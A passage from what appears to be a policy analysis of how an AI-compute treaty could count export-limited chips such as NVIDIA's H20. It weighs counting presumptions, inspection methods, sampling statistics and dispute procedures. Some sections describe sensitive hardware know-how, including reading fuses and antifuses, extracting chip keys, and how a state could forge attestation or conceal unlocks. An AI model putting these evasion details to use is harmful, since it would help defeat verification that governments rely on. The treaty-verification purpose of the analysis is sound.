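| Total | 1.82 | 3.09 |
| Share of the world total | 9% | 15% |

The shares use a world total of 20 million, which ChinaTalk took from Epoch AI. For the full-type column, the 1.27 million is added to that total. The table leaves out another million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, since a treaty would presumably count those against the countries where they are located. It also assumes that none of the smuggled or Chinese-made chips are limited variants.

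Some of these figures are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips is about 190,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000. With that median, China's total would be about 2.0 million as shipped and 3.3 million under a full-type rule. The overcount is less uncertain because it depends mainly on legal H20 sales, and IFP reached a similar number, about 1.46 million chips.

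A full-type rule would change which company appears to supply most of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA by rated speed. ChinaTalk's figures put Huawei's chips at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and NVIDIA's legal sales at about 440,000. The rule would count NVIDIA's H20s at full capability, which would raise its figure to 1.7 million.

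China would have a stronger complaint than the Soviet Union had about Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The Soviet Union could have put MIRVed missiles in those silos whenever it liked, but China didn't choose the H20's limits and may be unable to remove them. A full-type rule would count against China the capability that an American company had removed to comply with American law. The overcount would also make up 41% of China's full-type total, whereas all 180 launchers in the two missile fields took up 22% of the relevant limit.

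The American total would rise much less, mostly because of ordinary lesser products such as the plug-in H100. But TPP may overstate the capability of newer American-owned chips. The B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and TPP uses whichever format gives the higher result. IFP's server figures give the B300 a TPP of 54,000, equal to 3.4 H100s. It counts as only 2.3 H100s by 8-bit speed, which IFP considers a better guide to most current training. An American negotiator who insisted on full-type counts for the H20 could expect a Chinese negotiator to insist on 4-bit figures for the B300.

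The H20's overcount should matter less over time. IFP reported in December 2025 that Chinese regulators had banned imports of the chip, so the number in China may not grow much. If China kept every H20 and its as-shipped total reached 5 million H100-equivalents, the overcount would fall to 20% of China's full-type total. The overcount could grow again if another limited chip sold in large numbers, as the RTX PRO 5500 reportedly has.

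## What evidence could justify a lower count for a limited chip?

A full-type count is too high for an H20 unless someone can restore its full capability, in which case an as-shipped count is too low. A treaty could make the choice of count depend on evidence, but it would still need a presumption about which count applies until someone proves otherwise.

### Two presumptions

Under a full-type presumption, a limited variant counts as its full type until its owner or maker shows that the limit is lasting. Under an as-shipped presumption, it counts at the capability it had when it left the factory until someone shows that it can be unlocked. There is no public proof either way for the H20, so a million of them would count as 15.8 billion TPP under the first presumption and 2.4 billion under the second.

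A full-type presumption puts the burden of proof on the owner of the hardware. This is usually sensible, because an owner can open its racks to inspectors, while a rival can't prove what happens in a building it can't enter. SALT II similarly required visible differences on aircraft that a state wanted to exclude from the bomber count. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further, requiring the owner to power off AI hardware if the agreement's technical body judges that inspectors can't get enough assurance about what the hardware is doing. This provision concerns the use of chips rather than their count, but it also resolves doubt against the owner.

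The owner of an H20 knows very little about how NVIDIA limited the chip. NVIDIA knows, but it is an American company, and the United States would benefit if China's chips counted in full. A Chinese owner could therefore fail to prove its case because the American side withheld design details. To prevent this, a treaty could require each government to make its chipmakers disclose how they limited a product, or it could accept tests that don't need the maker's help.

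An as-shipped presumption avoids that problem, but a state that discovered an unlock would benefit from keeping it secret. Its rival would have to catch a restored chip or steal the method to learn of it.

Evidence could also lower a count in steps. An H20 would start at 15,832. If its owner showed that the missing blocks were permanently off, but not how NVIDIA had limited the matrix cores, the count would fall to about 9,355. Proof of both limits would lower it to 2,368.

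### What inspectors could examine

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it misses | Does the chip survive? | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the die | The variant has a smaller or different die | Whether the blocks on the die work | Usually | Layout of the large blocks |
| Count of memory chips and link wiring | Parts are absent today | Later refits, unused circuits on the die | Yes, if the parts are outside the sealed package | Few |
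| Physical reading of fuses | The maker blew certain fuses on that chip | Ways around the fuses, other batches | No | Circuit details, possibly keys |
| Benchmark | The chip reached a certain speed | Whether it could go faster | Yes | Almost none |
| Signed firmware report | A genuine chip started with a known firmware version | Later tampering, other signed versions | Yes | Almost none |

#### The die and the parts around it

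A different die is the strongest evidence, since an owner can't restore circuits that were never there. Inspectors shouldn't rely on the label. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a survey of memory cards with the same brand and capacity but very different chips inside.

Huang's own method works because silicon is transparent to some infrared light. He used a modified digital camera to photograph the large structures of a chip through the back of its die while the chip was still on its circuit board. In one picture, each pixel covered about 1.9 microns. The H100's arithmetic blocks would be easy to find at that scale. If all 144 together took up half the die, each would be about 1.7 millimetres, or 900 pixels, across.

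The picture would not show whether a block was switched off, because a disabled block has the same layout as a working one. Inspectors would also need a reference picture, though they could make their own from a full product bought on the open market. They would have to take off the heat sink and any lid to reach the back of the die. Huang tested the method on small, older chips, and a large accelerator may be harder to photograph.

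Missing memory on a graphics card is simpler to check, because inspectors can open the card and count the chips. An X-ray might help with memory inside a sealed package. However, Huang notes that ordinary X-rays can show the size of a die but little of its circuitry, so a blank piece of silicon might pass for a memory stack, or a memory stack for blank silicon. Inspectors can also see whether a board lacks the wiring for some links, but the circuits that drive those links may still be on the die.

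The owner could add parts after the inspectors leave. Seals would help, as long as a broken seal is obvious at the next visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates checking chips for tampering as easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI hardware, since making a chip that no state could tamper with is much harder than making one that shows the damage.

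#### Reading the fuses

A chip can report its own fuse settings, but then inspectors have to trust the chip. A laboratory can check independently by stripping the die and examining the fuses with an electron microscope, which can distinguish a blown fuse from an intact one (*Defense-in-Depth*, 2019). Some chips instead use antifuses, which block current until the maker programs them. Antifuses are harder to read, but Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) read them with a focused ion beam in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*. IOActive's *RP2350HackingChallenge* (2025) estimated that someone with the right equipment would need days. An H100 might take longer because its features are much finer than those of the chip they examined.

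Zonenberg and his colleagues were demonstrating an attack. Chipmakers often store encryption keys in the same kind of memory, so a laboratory that can confirm that a block is off may also be able to copy the keys. A treaty could limit inspectors to the fuses that disable blocks and have both sides supervise the work, but the inspectors would need the maker's map to identify those fuses.

Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up this kind of examination by stripping several copies of a chip to different depths and scanning them at the same time. That would destroy more chips, and it may not become routine for some time. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive tests on hardware samples. The framework's developers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

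*Trojan Awakener* (2021) describes how a laser aimed at the back of a chip can reveal the state of its circuits while the clock is stopped. In principle, this could show whether a chip has loaded the setting that keeps a block off, without stripping any layers. But this wouldn't prove the block is permanently off, because *Security through Transparency* reports that researchers have re-enabled disabled cores on a small microcontroller.

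### What a benchmark proves

Baker and colleagues warn that a chip designer might publish false specifications, and suggest comparing new devices with known ones as a rough check. For an H20, inspectors could time matrix multiplication in every number format and compare the times with those of a chip they trust.

If an H20 performs well above a TPP of 2,368 in a test, its limit has failed. A normal result proves much less, because the chip would run at the same speed whether NVIDIA had blown a fuse, locked a firmware setting, or left a setting that the owner turned down before the test. The test therefore can't show whether the chip could run faster later, and the case for a lower count depends on that.

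Inspectors should probably test a chip first as they find it, then again after restarting it with the owner's software replaced. Restarting can erase a temporary unlock, but an owner whose software stays in place can slow the chip down for the test. Inspectors could then try every published unlock. A chip that withstood them all would have a stronger case for a lower count, but only until someone found a new unlock.

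### Firmware reports and the maker's keys

Newer accelerators can report which firmware they are running, a process called remote attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes this process on NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA gives each chip a unique secret key fixed in the hardware. When the chip starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign the report. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash, a short code that changes if the measured firmware or setting changes. Whoever checks the report first confirms that the chip's certificates lead back to NVIDIA, then compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA also supplies.

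If everything matches, a genuine NVIDIA chip has started with firmware that NVIDIA recognises. This evidence is useful and easy to collect from thousands of chips, but a matching hash doesn't show that the firmware enforces a cap. To establish that, inspectors would have to read the firmware's source code and confirm that it compiles to firmware with the same hash. They would also have to look for ways around the cap in the hardware, and NVIDIA does not publish what most of the chip's control registers do.

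*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, so it might miss a later attack on the running firmware. A state could also try to extract a chip's secret key and use it to sign false reports. MIRI cautions that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

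The maker's keys are a bigger problem when the maker belongs to one of the parties. If NVIDIA lifted a cap only in American data centres, it could also add the new firmware's hash to the list of accepted values, and the chips would pass attestation while running at full speed. So a report that relies entirely on the maker's signature gives the other party little more assurance than the maker's word would.

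Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides create the reference values together, by running an approved start-up in a protected environment, and that they be able to revoke keys. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) go further in *Interim Report*, proposing that a quorum of authorised parties sign every firmware update. If both the United States and China had to sign, neither could lift a cap alone, but either could block an urgent security fix unless the treaty had a procedure for such fixes.

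Evidence that a limit will last would be easiest to arrange for new chips. Petrie and colleagues proposed putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate security processor, and they expected development to take several years. A chip already in use may have its first start-up code burned in permanently and be permanently built to accept the maker's key. If a limit on such a chip depends on signed firmware, it is hard to prove to anyone who doesn't trust the maker that the limit will last.

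### How many chips would inspectors have to test?

Suppose an owner has restored 1% of a large stock. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is still limited is 99%, and the chance that 300 random chips are all still limited is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049.

If about 1% of the chips have been restored, inspectors who test 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the test always detects a restored chip. If it detects only half of them, inspectors need to test about 600 for the same chance. The size of the stock hardly matters, so 300 tests work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

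Whether 1% is good enough depends on the restoration factor. Fully restoring 1% of a stock of H20s would add 5.7% to its as-shipped total, compared with 0.4% for a stock of RTX 5090Ds. The next table shows how many tests give a 95% chance of detecting a 1% gain in the total.

| Restoration | Share of chips restored for a 1% gain | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| H20, fully restored | 0.18% | About 1,700 |
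| H20, matrix limit lifted | 0.34% | About 880 |
| RTX 5090D, cap removed | 2.4% | About 120 |

The sample has to be random and consist of real chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly set up non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend choosing chips by serial number, then using attestation to confirm each chip's identity while it is powered on.

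They also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, mainly to prove that the chips are still in the right country. They cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of failures. At that rate, the owner of a million chips already replaces 4,500 a year, so giving up 300 for testing would add little burden. If the laboratory destroyed the chips to read their fuses, replacing 300 H20s would cost about $3.6 million.

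A chip has no power while it is being shipped, so a software unlock that disappears at shutdown would leave no trace. Requests to return chips would be better at catching new memory chips or altered fuses. To catch such an unlock, inspectors would have to arrive without warning and test chips while they were running.

No sample, however large, can detect chips that the owner restores after the inspection. Spreading the tests over the year helps detect lasting changes. If inspectors test 25 chips a month and an owner permanently restores 1% of the stock halfway through the year, the remaining 150 tests have a 78% chance of finding at least one restored chip. The chance would be much lower if the owner could reverse the unlock in minutes.

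Baker and colleagues list several ways to check that approved firmware stays in place between visits. Inspectors could send queries at random times and require a quick answer, or chips could have a counter that records any operation without approved firmware. Electricity meters could separately check whether the chips had been running. These methods are more promising than a yearly benchmark for verifying a cap, but most current chips would need changes to support all of them.

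Physical evidence about fuses lasts longer because the owner can't easily reverse a blown fuse. If a laboratory randomly samples 300 H20s from one production batch and finds the right fuses blown in all of them, it can be fairly confident that the same fuses are blown in at least 99% of the batch. The next batch would need its own sample.

### Should one unlocked chip reclassify the whole type?

If SALT II's flight-test rule applied to chips, a hobbyist who published a tool for removing a chip's limits could put several governments over their caps within a day.

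The rule would also invite sabotage. If the H20's matrix limit is in firmware, someone at NVIDIA could leak a signed version of the firmware without the limit. China's count for its H20s would then jump even if no Chinese owner had installed the leaked version.

Ignoring hobbyists would still be a mistake, because any state can download what they publish. The response to a published method should depend on whether it works on other chips and how much time and money it takes. If a program lifts the cap on most units, the count should probably change for the whole product. A laboratory that spends a week restoring one chip has shown much less about the other units, and a treaty could respond by having inspectors check more chips for signs of the same work.

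The new count should also reflect what the unlock achieves, which may fall well short of the full type, as it did with the CMP 170HX. For a method that lifted the H20's matrix limit on 80% of units, the average would be

2,368 + 0.8 × 6,987 = 7,958.

#### Disputed claims

Rumours about locks and unlocks are common, and some are wrong. One forum post, for example, wrongly claimed that nobody could overclock the RTX 5090D. A claim alone therefore shouldn't change a chip's count. Someone who claims to have an unlock could give inspectors the method in confidence, and the inspectors could try it on 30 random chips from several batches. If the method works on at least 10% of units, the chance of at least one success is about 96% or higher. Until the results arrive, the treaty could bar owners from acquiring more of the chip and require extra inspections.

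This procedure fails if the claim comes from an intelligence agency that won't reveal its method. The agency may be telling the truth, but its rival has good reason to suspect a bluff. Without a test, the presumed count would have to stand.

#### A grace period

The invented owner from the previous section had an as-shipped total of 53.0 million TPP, which would fall under a cap of 60 million. If inspectors confirmed a method that lifts the matrix limit on all 5,000 of its H20s, its total would rise to 87.9 million. It would then have to give up about 3,000 of the H20s to get back under the cap.

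An owner who did nothing wrong needs time to sell, destroy or replace that many chips. But a long grace period would let it legally use the extra capability, which the cap was meant to prevent. The rules could require the owner to switch off the excess chips almost immediately and allow perhaps a year to dispose of them. Inspectors could seal the chips or keep checking that they stay off, as Scher and colleagues' draft requires for hardware whose use nobody can verify.

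The maker might also issue new firmware that closes the flaw. That should lower the count again only if the chip prevents owners from reinstalling the old version. Otherwise an owner could install the fix for the inspection and remove it afterwards.

#### Who decides

The owner wants a low count, its rival wants a high one, and the maker may belong to either side. A joint commission like SALT II's would give both governments a say, but either could then reject good evidence. If the rule presumed that every chip had its type's full capability, an American veto would keep the H20 at 15,832 even if China had proved that the chip's limits would last. If the rule presumed the capability as shipped, a Chinese veto would keep the H20 at 2,368 even after a confirmed unlock.

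An independent technical body could instead decide by majority vote, with a fixed deadline and published standards of proof. Experts could settle most of the engineering questions that way. But neither government seems likely to let them, because so much of China's total depends on the answer.
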